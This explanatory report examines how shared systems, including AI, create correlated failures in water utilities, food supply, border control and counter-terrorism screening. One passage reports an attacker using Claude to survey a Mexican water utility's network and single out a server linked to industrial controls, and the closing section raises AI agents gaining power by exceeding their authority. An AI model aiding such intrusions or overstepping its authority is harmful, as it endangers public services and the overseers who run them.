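Hammer's blog post, which collects federal records, describes two intrusions. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was reachable from the internet and still had its factory password. Staff disconnected it and ran the station by hand. Federal agencies later counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems, and attributed the attacks to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary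 Guard. In January 2024, a group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes.

Basic security weaknesses are common in US water systems. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic federal security requirements. Some still used default passwords, shared one login among all staff or let former employees keep their access. The inspected systems may not be typical of the country, but even a much lower share would leave thousands of utilities exposed.

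A larger wave of attacks began in July 2026. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents in at least seven states since 27 July, including loss of pressure and flooding. The attackers locked staff out of internet-facing controllers. A week later, CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reported attacks in a dozen or more states. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026). Officials suspected Iranian-backed hackers, but investigators had not publicly confirmed this in the first days.

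The harm was limited. In Braham, Minnesota, the attack stopped the well and the treatment plant, but CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant* reports that staff had them running again in under two hours. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) explains that nobody lost water because the town's tower usually holds two days' supply. Plymouth, also in Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations and switched them to manual operation. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation elsewhere. The FBI and EPA found that the damage depended on what each controller did and on whether staff could run the equipment by hand.

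These attacks weaken the assumption that small utilities fail separately. More than 30 Minnesota systems lost control of equipment within two days, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. They didn't share a control room or an AI model, but attackers targeted the same type of controller everywhere. The FBI and EPA also noted that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. Some utilities may not know which equipment is online, because contractors sometimes installed mobile connections without documenting them.

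### The intrusion at a Mexican utility

AI also makes it easier to attack many utilities. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of a campaign between December 2025 and February 2026 in which an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial equipment, to help analyse it.

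The attacker entered the utility's office network in January, then used Claude to survey it. Claude found a server connected to the utility's industrial systems and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems. Attempts to log in to the server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

So the intrusion was serious for the utility's data but did not affect the water. Dragos concluded that AI had made the attackers faster, cutting days or weeks of tool-building to hours, but had not given them new techniques. Dragos sells security for industrial sites, so it has a commercial interest in advising utilities to improve their monitoring. But it also says it does not currently see attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, which a company would not say if it only wanted to frighten customers.

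The attackers in the American incidents in July may also have used AI. Officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that played a key role in those attacks, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*. Small towns once had some protection because few attackers had studied their old and specialised equipment. AI can supply that knowledge, so one attacker can now reach many utilities with little extra work. A separate risk is that attackers could take over an AI system that controls water.

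### Would one platform be safer?

Suppose a single company offered to run the control software for thousands of small utilities, using one AI model to set pumps and doses. It could give every employee a separate login, install updates promptly and have security staff on duty at night. It could also notice immediately if thirty towns lost contact with the same type of controller, a pattern no single town could see.

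But the company would need the power to change settings at every site. Even if it served only 5 per cent of America's community water systems, a stolen administrator account or a faulty update could reach 2,500 of them, compared with about 100 that attackers targeted in July 2026. Neighbouring towns hit by the same fault would have no tankers, bottled water or technicians to lend each other.

Utilities don't need a centralised platform to fix the weaknesses that attackers have used so far. They can change passwords and take controllers off the open internet while keeping control of their own pumps. The American Water Works Association, whose members include water utilities and professionals, supports nationwide minimum security requirements but warns that one set of rules is unlikely to suit systems of every size (AWWA, 2026).

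But leaving the work to each utility hasn't been enough. The EPA tried to require basic measures but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. TechRadar reported that on 17 November 2026, more than three months after the July warnings, the security company Securin still found 791 controllers of one of the targeted models online. Some may belong to other industries. Small utilities would probably do best to share money, experts and security monitoring, but not the power to change settings, and to have someone check that each utility has closed its known gaps.

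### From the field to the shop

Food goes through many stages from farm to customer, and AI could make mistakes at each one. A farmer may use an app to decide what to plant or when to spray. Shops forecast what customers will buy and send orders to a wholesaler, which stores goods from thousands of producers and delivers them by lorry. Fresh food also needs refrigeration throughout. The scenarios in this part are hypothetical unless they describe a past event.

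A shared forecast can reduce stocks even if it is more accurate than the forecasts it replaces. Suppose a hundred shops each sell about 100 cases of rice a week. Their managers' forecasts are typically wrong by 20 cases, so each shop keeps twice that, 40 cases, in reserve. They then all adopt one AI model that is typically wrong by only 10 cases, and each shop cuts its reserve to 20. The shops have less money tied up in stock, and in most weeks nobody notices a difference.

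One week a storm warning makes customers buy 30 more cases per shop than predicted. The old reserves would have left every shop with 10 cases to spare, but the new ones leave every shop 10 cases short, so no shop can lend to another.

| | Managers' forecasts | Shared AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error per shop | 20 cases | 10 cases |
| Reserve per shop | 40 cases | 20 cases |
| Reserve in all hundred shops | 4,000 cases | 2,000 cases |
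| After the storm rush | 1,000 cases left | 1,000 cases short |

The wholesaler is in the same position as a power grid whose regions share one demand forecast. Total orders from the hundred shops would typically be wrong by 100 cases if the shops' errors were independent, but by 1,000 if the model makes the same error everywhere. A reserve of 200 cases is twice the typical error when errors are independent, but only a fifth of it when they are shared. If the wholesaler uses the same model, it may also have cut its reserve for the same reason as the shops. When all the shops then order extra to refill their shelves, the model may treat these orders as higher demand and order far too much.

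A refrigerated warehouse can cool its contents more than usual while electricity is cheap, then run its machinery less until the price falls again. If one program does this at every warehouse, they will all be warmest at the same hour, and a power cut at that hour would spoil the most food.

### When every farmer gets the same advice

Farm advice can backfire when too many farmers follow it. Suppose that an app correctly predicts a high price for beans and advises ten thousand maize farmers to switch. Any one of them would gain by switching, but if they all do, the price of beans collapses and maize runs short. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, the harm comes from many people acting on the same advice, and it can happen even if the app makes no error about any individual farm.

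A single adviser could also prevent this better than many separate ones. It has data on how many farmers are asking, so it could recommend beans to some of them and maize to the rest. Separate apps that use the same market prices might all recommend beans, since none has access to the others' advice. Whether a single adviser does better depends on whether the developers make the model account for the effect of its own advice, and on whether farmers accept getting different recommendations.

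Identical planting choices also expose a harvest to a single disease or pest. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop. Many companies sold the seed, but most of their hybrids had the same inherited weakness. An AI system that recommended the highest-yielding variety to every farmer could create the same problem without anyone intending it. The risk wouldn't show up in the system's record, because its advice would have been right every year until the disease arrived.

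### The UNFI shutdown of June 2025

Shops can also run short when there is plenty of food. United Natural Foods (UNFI), a wholesaler, supplies 30,000 grocery stores in North America with goods from 11,000 suppliers, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). On 5 June 2025, it discovered an intruder in its computers and took some of its systems offline, which left it unable to fill orders normally. Five days later, some shelves were empty at a New York branch of Whole Foods (Grantham-Philips, *Cyberattack on Whole Foods supplier that left store shelves bare*, 2025).

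The attack caused a shortage by disrupting information. UNFI still had its warehouses and suppliers, but a warehouse with thousands of products can't work at normal speed if staff don't know which shop ordered what. A wholesaler would face much the same problem if its AI ordering system stopped, or if staff had to disconnect it because they no longer trusted it.

UNFI announced in mid-July that its core operations were back to normal. Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reports that the attack reduced its sales growth for the quarter by about 5 per cent, or roughly $400 million. Many customers could presumably buy the same products elsewhere, so the attack mostly hurt the company and its shops. In Britain, where attackers hit the food retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op that spring, the effects were more serious in remote areas. Supermarkets there already had little stock, and an adviser at the security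 firm NCC Group told Grantham-Philips that some people were going without basic goods. The harm from a supplier's failure therefore depends on whether customers have another shop nearby, as well as on the supplier's size.

Food companies with little else in common can also depend on the same software supplier. In November 2024, attackers hit Blue Yonder, which sells AI forecasting and other supply-chain software. The attack disrupted a warehouse system for fresh food at the British supermarket Morrisons and staff scheduling at Starbucks in North America. A plan that listed only the two companies' food suppliers would have missed this connection.

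### Losing a source of warning

Countries that depend on food aid need early warning as well as stocks, because ships and lorries take months to arrange. The United States set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after a famine in Ethiopia surprised governments. Its analysts use satellite images, harvest reports and market prices to forecast hunger about eight months ahead. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) describes a recent forecast of crisis conditions in parts of Ethiopia until January 2027, with crop losses in two eastern zones estimated at more than 40 per cent.

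Chase-Lubitz (2025), in *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze*, reported that the famine early warning network went offline on 30 January 2025, when the US government froze foreign aid. Its forecasts and computers were working, but all its money came from one source, so one authority could shut it down even though its analysts had many sources of data.

When FEWS NET shut down, other researchers lost data too. Kent, in *A US-run system alerts the world to famines*, describes a University of Colorado Boulder team whose model forecasts water demand in Kenya. The model both supplied data to FEWS NET and relied on data from it, so the shutdown made its forecasts less reliable. An AI forecasting model trained on FEWS NET's data could have the same weakness while appearing to be an independent backup.

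The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a coalition of United Nations agencies, charities and governments, also assesses hunger, but its country analyses rely on volunteers, while FEWS NET had full-time staff and updated its forecasts more often. Daniel Maxwell, a food-security researcher at Tufts University, told Kent that losing FEWS NET had less immediate effect than the freeze on food aid. He expected the lack of warnings to matter more once aid resumed, because the United States would have no good way to decide where to send it.

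FEWS NET relaunched its website in June 2025 and gradually restored its coverage. Staff also had to fill gaps in data collection, according to FEWS NET (2025). Such gaps remain a problem for a model that compares this year with earlier ones, even after the service returns.

A partial failure in 2026 was harder to notice. FEWS NET stopped updating its reports on Somalia over the summer, although about 6.5 million people there faced acute food insecurity, and left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of an August briefing, while the rest of the service continued. According to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026), Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior US aid official, discovered the gap on a flight to Somalia, when he saw the country as a grey outline on the map. After several organisations protested, the State Department said reporting on the three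 countries would resume in September. Software that ranks countries by their latest warning could place Somalia too low because of such a gap, whereas a human reader may wonder why the country is grey.

### How much time a stock buys

If a stock of size S serves a demand of D per hour and new supply still arrives at a rate of P, the stock lasts

T = S / (D − P)

hours, as long as demand exceeds supply. A tower with two days' supply lasts 48 hours if the treatment plant stops completely and 96 hours if the plant still runs at half of demand. People have to notice the fault and repair it, or bring in supplies from elsewhere, within that time.

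The figures below are rough and vary widely between places.

| Service | Usual buffer | What shortens it | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Almost none, so reserve power stations and batteries must respond within seconds | Running lines and generators near their limits | A cascade already under way |
| Water | Hours to about two days in towers and tanks | Fires, burst pipes, pumping only when power is cheap | Contaminated water already in the tank |
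| Fresh and chilled food | Days | Power cuts, ordering to match a precise forecast | Spoiled food |
| Dry and tinned food | Weeks | Panic buying | Food in the wrong place |

Buffers protect better against a service that stops than against one that keeps delivering the wrong thing. If a controller adds too much of a treatment chemical to the water for six hours, a large tank may dilute the chemical, but it also holds the affected water, and staff then have to flush the tank and the pipes. Similarly, a warehouse full of food is little help during a recall if nobody knows which boxes are unsafe.

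A buffer can also hide the failure that is using it up. After a pump stops, taps run normally until the tower is nearly empty, so customers don't complain. If the level sensor has frozen at "full", staff may learn of the problem only when the pressure drops and the two-day buffer is already gone. A large fault in an electricity grid is obvious within seconds, although that is too fast for people to prevent the damage. Water utilities and food companies have time to act, but only if they measure their stocks independently of the system that manages them. In many places, it would be enough for a worker to look into the tank or count the boxes once a day.

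## What could go wrong when AI watches borders and looks for terrorists?

Border forces and counter-terrorism agencies rarely have a check as simple as looking into a water tank, because the people they look for try to stay hidden. Smugglers who learn where the cameras are take another route, and plotters who learn that an agency tracks phones stop carrying them. A detection system can therefore become less accurate without anything in it breaking, so its past record is weaker evidence of how well it works now than it would be for a model that forecasts water demand.

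Border and counter-terrorism agencies often never learn whether a decision was right. If an officer turns a traveller away as a suspected terrorist, nobody finds out what he would have done in the country. If a smuggler gets through unnoticed, the agency has no record of the mistake. A utility, by contrast, learns within a day that its demand forecast was wrong, and engineers can use the error to improve the model.

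Agencies have a good reason to keep their methods secret, since a published method is easier to evade, but secrecy also keeps researchers, journalists and courts from testing whether the methods work. A false match is also less likely than a power cut to prompt joint complaints, because it affects one traveller rather than a whole district, and that traveller may never learn what caused it.

### Towers, gates and shared databases

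A sensor tower carries cameras and often radar. On newer American towers along the Mexican border, software classifies moving objects as people, vehicles or animals and alerts an agent, who decides whether to send a patrol. One agent can then watch a long stretch of border if the equipment works. In October 2024, NBC News reported that, according to an internal Border Patrol memo, about 150 of 500 cameras on an older set of towers were out of service.

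A biometric gate, or e-gate, reads the photograph stored on a passport's chip, takes a new picture of the traveller and scores how similar the two faces are. It opens if the score is above a threshold and the traveller passes the other checks. Lowering the threshold sends fewer honest travellers to a desk but lets more impostors through on borrowed passports.

Comparing each traveller's face with a whole watch list produces far more false matches than comparing it with one passport photo. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. With 10,000 faces on the list, about 1 per cent of innocent travellers would be wrongly matched, or about 1,000 people a day at an airport with 100,000 daily arrivals. If three agencies merged their lists into one with 30,000 faces, the same software would produce roughly three times as many false alarms.

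Databases connect the gates and desks to each other. The European Union runs several for border and police work, and its agency eu-LISA is building tools to profile and assess travellers by algorithm, according to *Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025), a report from the civil-liberties group Statewatch. Jones and Lanneau add that the EU has paid technology and consulting companies billions of euros to build and run its databases, which leaves public agencies dependent on those companies. They also criticise how little the public can find out. The EU's innovation hub for internal security, which has coordinated work on traveller profiling, doesn't publish its agendas or minutes, and EU law exempts the large databases from its AI rules until 2030. Statewatch campaigns against such systems, but Jones and Lanneau acknowledge that they found no "smoking guns".

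### When the gates stop working

On 7 May 2024, e-gates stopped working at airports across Britain. The country had more than 270 of them at 15 airports and rail terminals. The Home Office said engineers had detected a network problem at 7:44 p.m. and the gates were working again shortly after midnight. Belfast International Airport had no e-gates but also reported trouble with its border systems, which suggests the fault was in something the sites shared rather than in the gates. A similar failure had hit the gates on a holiday weekend a year earlier.

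Border officers checked passports by hand as a fallback, but this was much slower. If, for example, 4,000 people land every hour and officers can check only 1,500, the queue grows by 2,500 an hour and reaches 10,000 after four hours. The Home Office said the outage had not compromised border security and showed no sign of a cyberattack. Outsiders had no way to check the claim about border security, because probably nobody would have known if a wanted person had got past a hurried officer.

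Problems with the EU's Entry/Exit System have developed more slowly and lasted longer. For short-stay visitors from outside the EU, the system replaces passport stamps with a central record of each crossing, a facial image and fingerprints. Twenty-nine countries began introducing it in stages on 12 October 2025. In December, the airport association ACI Europe reported that border checks were taking up to 70 per cent longer and passengers were waiting up to three hours at peak times, even though countries then had to register only a tenth of eligible travellers. ACI Europe blamed outages, missing self-service kiosks and too few border guards. At the end of December, Portugal suspended the system at Lisbon airport for three months.

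The EU set 10 April 2026 for full operation and let countries suspend parts of the system at crowded crossings after that date. In February, airport and airline associations were still reporting waits of up to two hours and warning of four hours or more in the summer. These associations want short queues and don't face the consequences of a missed overstayer, so they may underrate the system's benefits. The staged introduction let countries find the problems while they could still stamp passports.

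Both systems use trained models to match faces, but the British authorities blamed a network and the airports blamed outages, equipment and staffing. A network failure can make the AI in a gate useless even when the AI itself works perfectly.

A central record also creates an error that passport stamps did not. The Entry/Exit System automatically calculates who has stayed too long. If an outage kept it from recording a traveller's departure, it could list her as an overstayer after she had gone home, and a border officer in any of the 29 countries might question her on her next trip.

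### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

The worst failure of a remotely operated border involved no known AI fault. According to PBS, the barrier between Israel and the Gaza Strip was about 40 miles long and 20 feet high. It had surveillance equipment, remote-controlled machine guns and a deep layer of concrete to block tunnels. Israel completed a billion-dollar upgrade in 2021. DW reports that after a war that May, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) publicly concluded that the underground section had reduced infiltration to a minimum.

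On the morning of 7 October 2023, about 5,000 gunmen from Hamas, which governed Gaza, and other armed groups broke through the fence between Gaza and Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* cites IDF figures of 114 breaches in the fence, and 3,889 rockets and 57 drones used to support the attack.

The attackers targeted the parts that the rest depended on. The Middle East Institute describes reports, based partly on Hamas's own footage, that drones dropped explosives on the generators of communications towers and on some of the remote-controlled guns. Snipers shot at cameras and ammunition boxes. The barrier had many sensors and guns, but if they all sent data through the same few towers, those towers were a common cause of failure.

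Surveillance did not fail everywhere at once, though. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* gives the IDF's minute-by-minute account of the Nahal Oz base, where soldiers known as lookouts monitored part of the border. At 6:31 a.m., two minutes after the rockets began, a lookout spotted the first group of attackers before it reached the fence and reported it. At 6:38 another lookout reported a large breach about a kilometre away. The team tried to call for mortar fire, but communication problems and fighting at the mortar outpost prevented it. By 6:42 the lookouts' commander had given all forces a full picture of where the attackers were.

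Few soldiers were there to use this information. The base had 162 soldiers that morning, about half the weekday number, because the IDF let more of them go home at weekends. One sentry guarded the gate. The watchtowers on the perimeter were empty, with their machine guns locked in storage. The lookouts' control room was where the enemy could see it, according to Israel National News, and attackers set fire to it at midday. Fifty-three soldiers from the base died, including 16 lookouts.

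People who have studied the disaster disagree about how much of it to blame on technology. In early assessments given to The New York Times and relayed by Australian Jewish News' *Gaza fence limitations*, four senior Israeli security officials blamed over-reliance on the remote-controlled fence. The IDF had stationed few soldiers there partly because it relied on the fence and partly because it had moved troops to the West Bank. The fence's creator replied that it had never been meant to stop a mass invasion by itself, according to VINnews' *Gaza Fence Not Designed to Prevent Mass Invasion on Its Own* (2023). Doron Avital, a former special-forces commander interviewed in Lappin's *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (2025), blames both growing dependence on technology and decades of centralised command, which he said had left units in the field without the freedom to adapt.

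The official inquiries put more weight on what the IDF believed about Hamas. In 2022 the IDF had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass ground invasion, which it called "Jericho Wall", but most officers considered the plan unrealistic. According to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*, the IDF's first report found no deep discussion of the question "What if we are wrong?" In November 2025, a committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman concluded that Israel had enough information to raise an alert and had failed to act on it. For example, the lookouts' reports of unusual movements near the fence reached divisional and regional commanders, who didn't recognise the movements as preparations for an attack.

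The border was thinly manned because of both the technology and commanders' beliefs about the threat. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the regional command's worst case before the war was an infiltration by about 70 attackers at two places. A barrier with a small force behind it may have been adequate for that. The IDF's inquiry found that confidence in the barrier led to fewer troops along it, and All Israel News reports that fewer than 700 soldiers faced the attack. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israeli television alleged that commanders had also reduced how far tanks and armoured vehicles could drive, and had sent new detection systems to the northern border instead of Gaza.

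More or better sensors alone would probably not have changed the outcome much, because the lookouts saw the attackers in time to report them and the army already had their plan. The technology did most of its damage earlier, because commanders came to believe it let them manage with fewer soldiers. Those soldiers were the fallback if the sensors failed. An AI system using the same cameras would have lost its view when the snipers hit them. It might have drawn more attention to the unusual movements beforehand, but only if officers had believed it more readily than they believed the lookouts.

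Most of these findings come from the army's investigations of itself. A review of its 25 inquiries judged only nine thorough and reliable, according to Ynetnews. Those nine included the inquiry into how the border defence was designed. The review graded the inquiry into the army's view of Hamas as partial, and the one into the night before the attack as unfit for learning. The officer who commanded the Gaza division still denies that it collapsed, Ynetnews' *'Can you guarantee it won't happen again?'* reports, although the army's report found that attackers had effectively defeated the division for several hours.

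Nobody outside the army has yet done the same work with full powers. In June 2026 Israel's High Court told the State Comptroller, the government's auditor, to stop four of his audits, including one on the defence of the Gaza border (Walla, *בג"ץ*, 2026). The military inquiries did not examine political leaders' decisions (Benson, *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*, 2026). On 25 November 2026, parliament gave preliminary approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a bill for an independent state commission (Karmel, *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*). The bill must pass three more votes to become law.

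### Looking for 500 people among 50 million

Invading gunmen are visible once they arrive, but a counter-terrorism agency looks for a few people who behave almost like everyone else. Because there are so few of them, even an excellent test produces mostly false alarms.

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, 500 are plotting attacks. An AI system screens everyone's records, correctly flagging 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of innocent people. It will flag 495 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people, so only about 1 per cent of the people it flags are plotters.

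Statisticians call the share of plotters in the population the base rate. If the base rate is p, the share of plotters caught is s and the share of innocent people wrongly flagged is f, the proportion of flags that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is one in 100,000, so the odds that a person is a plotter are about 1 to 100,000 before the test. A flag multiplies those odds by about 990, which raises them to only about 1 to 100.

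Twenty minutes is very little time for an analyst to decide whether someone is planning a murder, but spending even that long on each flagged person would take about 16,800 hours, or a year's work for roughly ten analysts.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The table shows the results when the agency keeps only people whom both tests flag. In the third row, the second test is as accurate as the first, but their errors are about as correlated as those of leading language models (ρ = 0.5).

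| Screening | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 495 | 50,000 | 1% | 16,800 hours |
| Second test equally accurate, independent | 490 | 50 | 91% | 180 hours |
| Second test equally accurate, ρ = 0.5 | 493 | 25,000 | 2% | 8,500 hours |
| Second test weaker (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%), independent | 446 | 500 | 47% | 315 hours |

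Although it misses more plotters, the weaker independent test is far more useful than the accurate one that shares the first test's errors. Two models that both use phone records are likely to flag the same innocent people, such as taxi drivers, aid workers and journalists, whose jobs involve unusual patterns of travel and calls. Checking another source, such as witnesses or records of explosives purchases, is more likely to clear them.

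Real agencies would do worse than this example. Plotters who know about the test will try to avoid it, so the share it catches will fall. An agency also can't measure that share well, because it knows of so few real plotters. Even if a test catches all seven plotters an agency tries it on, its true rate could be as low as 65 per cent, because a test with that rate would catch all seven about one time in twenty.

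### SKYNET

SKYNET, an American programme that analysed mobile-phone records from Pakistan to look for al-Qaeda couriers, faced this difficulty. A machine-learning model searched for patterns in where people went, whom they called and how often they changed SIM cards. US National Security Agency (NSA) slides from 2012 described the programme and mentioned about 55 million phone users. The former contractor Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept published them in May 2015.

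The NSA had only seven known couriers to train and test the model on. It trained the model on six and tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen people. According to the slides, at a setting that missed half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of other people, and an improved version wrongly flagged 0.008 per cent.

Among 55 million people, these two rates correspond to about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. If there were 100 couriers in the country, the improved version would have found about 50, so roughly 1 per cent of its flags would have been right. Critics also argued that seven couriers were far too few to give meaningful error rates, especially if the couriers were alike in ways that others weren't.

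One of the highest-scoring people was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. An NSA slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He denied belonging to either. His job was to meet and interview militants, including Osama bin Laden, so his phone and travel records could well have looked like a courier's.

The slides don't support the suggestion in some press reports that drone strikes based on SKYNET might have killed thousands of innocent people. They describe a method for finding leads, but don't show whether analysts investigated the people on the list or whether anyone became a target because of it. The NSA has published no account of how it used the results. Zaidan sued the US government, fearing he was on a list of people to kill. A judge dismissed his claims in 2018 because he had not plausibly shown that he was on one, which a person has little chance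 of proving when the list is secret.

### Lavender

Reporting on Israel's Lavender system comes closer to describing an AI system whose errors killed people. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and that the army had used its output to choose people to bomb.

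*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) summarises claims that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong and that analysts sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The signs that counted against someone reportedly included frequent changes of phone or address, which are common among people living through a war.

The IDF rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said that analysts independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and its own rules. Both sides agree that the procedures included human checks, but disagree about what analysts did in practice. The officers are anonymous, the IDF has released no records that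 would settle the matter, and Sania and colleagues describe the claim that the army has stopped using Lavender as unconfirmed.

If the reported figures are right, checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 200 hours, compared with about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. A 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked.

The base rate could explain much of the difference between a system that is right nine times in ten and SKYNET or the invented national screen. Suppose that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.2 million people belonged to armed groups. The same test that was right 1 per cent of the time in the country of 50 million would then be right about 93 per cent of the time, with unchanged software. The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant, and Sania and colleagues criticise the definitions as loose. If a system labels a police officer or a former member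 as a fighter, analysts who use a broad definition will record that as correct.

The acceptable error rate depends on what happens after the system flags someone. A false alarm that leads an analyst to spend 20 minutes reading a person's file slightly harms that person's privacy. If the same error leads to an air strike, the harm is irreversible, and the strike may also kill the person's family.

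### How one wrong entry spreads

A less violent error can also be hard to reverse once it enters a shared database. In 2004, an FBI agent in California misread the instructions on a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, and ticked the wrong boxes. His mistake put her on the no-fly list. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. After she left the country, the United States revoked her visa, and she could not return to finish her work there.

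The government resisted her lawsuit for years, partly by invoking state secrets. The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. The following year, a federal judge ordered the government to find and correct every record that rested on it, because information in the central watch list spreads into many other agencies' systems. No AI was involved, but the steps would be the same if a model had made the first entry:

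- An official or a program makes a wrong entry in one database.
- Other agencies copy the entry, usually without the reason for it.
- Staff see the same warning in several places and take this as confirmation.
- Someone corrects the original, but some of the copies remain.
- A later update restores the error from one of those copies.

Suppose six databases hold a copy of one agent's mistake, and each has a 90 per cent chance of receiving the correction. The chance that all six are corrected is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. An AI system that draws on all six could then count the mistake as several pieces of evidence. To prevent this, each copy needs a link to its source, so that a correction can reach every database the error reached and software can recognise copies of the same claim.

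Local systems can spread an error too. Sania and colleagues describe Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read number plates in more than 6,000 cities and connect with national police databases, several of which are often out of date or wrong. If police recover a stolen car but nobody deletes the theft report, the owner could trigger an alert in any of those cities. Local groups and police departments run the cameras separately, so she may find that no single organisation is responsible for fixing the error. A central database can at least have one office responsible for mistakes, although the Ibrahim case shows that it may not help without a court order.

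### When past searches decide future ones

Earlier errors can also cause later ones. Suppose 2 per cent of travellers on each of two routes carry illegal goods. Last year, officers searched 800 people on the first route and 200 on the second, perhaps because of an old rumour. They found 16 smugglers on the first route and 4 on the second.

A model that learns from the number of finds will rate the first route four times as risky as the second. If it then divides next year's thousand searches in the same proportion, officers will again make about 16 finds on the first route and 4 on the second, and the model's forecast will look accurate. If it sends all the searches to the first route, it will receive no data from the second, and smugglers can switch to the second route unnoticed.

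Comparing the percentage of searches that find smugglers, instead of the number of smugglers found, removes this error, since the rate was 2 per cent on both routes. The rate can also mislead if officers search more thoroughly on one route or pick out the most suspicious people there. Random searches give a fairer comparison because they don't depend on earlier suspicion. They take up staff time and inconvenience innocent travellers, but without them the agency has no good way to tell whether its model is finding smugglers or repeating officers' past search patterns.

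The feedback loop is harder to break for terrorism, because random searches would almost never find a plotter. An agency may instead train its model on people whom analysts have judged suspicious. The model learns to imitate those judgements, including any prejudice in them. It will flag more people of the same kind, analysts will look at them closely, and some of the new files will become training data.

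Outside testing can catch such bias when an agency allows it. Amsterdam built a model called SlimmeCheck to look for welfare fraud. In tests before the full launch, the city found that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship and people with non-Western nationalities more often than others. The city abandoned it after several audits. SlimmeCheck was the only one of the six government and police systems in Sania and colleagues' study that officials formally dismantled, and the one with the most public information about its design.

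### The case for AI that sorts and people who decide

Despite these problems, counter-terrorism agencies have a strong reason to use AI, because they collect far more material than their staff can read. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), a study from the Royal United Services Institute, recommended a limited role for AI: translating, recognising speakers and objects, gathering material about a person from several sources, and flagging items for a human to review. The British intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the study, and Babuta and his colleagues omitted or changed some sensitive content in consultation with their partners, but the study still concluded that no use of AI it examined could replace human judgement, and that systems that try to predict what an individual will do were likely to be of limited value.

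In the example of 500 plotters, the AI's flags make the analysts' work nearly a thousand times more productive, even though 99 per cent of the flags are wrong. Analysts with 2,000 hours can review 6,000 people at 20 minutes each. If they picked those people at random from the whole country, they would have about a 6 per cent chance of including even one plotter. They could expect to include about 59 if they picked at random from the people the AI flagged.

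Sorting could also protect privacy, because analysts would read fewer innocent people's messages. Babuta and colleagues also give the opposing view that a search by software intrudes as much as a search by a person. AI may also lead agencies to process material they would otherwise have left alone. The effect on privacy depends partly on what the agency does with the 50,000 false alarms. Most people wrongly flagged lose little if the agency deletes the alarms after review, but any it keeps can spread through linked databases as warnings.

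The analysts' review needs to be the second, independent test, which it can't be if they see only the records that caused the flag or tend to accept the machine's suggestions. Babuta and colleagues recommend designing systems so that staff without technical training can understand and question the margins of error. An analyst who knows that 99 flags in 100 are wrong will probably read a file differently from one who sees only a red warning and a high score.

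Language models have improved greatly at translating and summarising since 2020, which strengthens the case for using them to prepare files. But plotters are still just as rare, which also limits how well an agency can check what its AI misses. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged people would reveal common mistakes, such as bad translations. In the example, however, only 5 plotters remain among nearly 50 million unflagged people, so a sample of 6,000 would almost certainly contain none.

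## Who or what could take control of the system, and could the loss be permanent?

Whoever controls a system that monitors every border or operates every pump has power over everyone who depends on it. An outsider can seize that power by breaking in, an AI agent can gain it by exceeding its authority, and leaders can use it against the public. A supplier can also withdraw its model, or lose permission to provide it, leaving users without a system they rely on.

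### Attackers and shared targets

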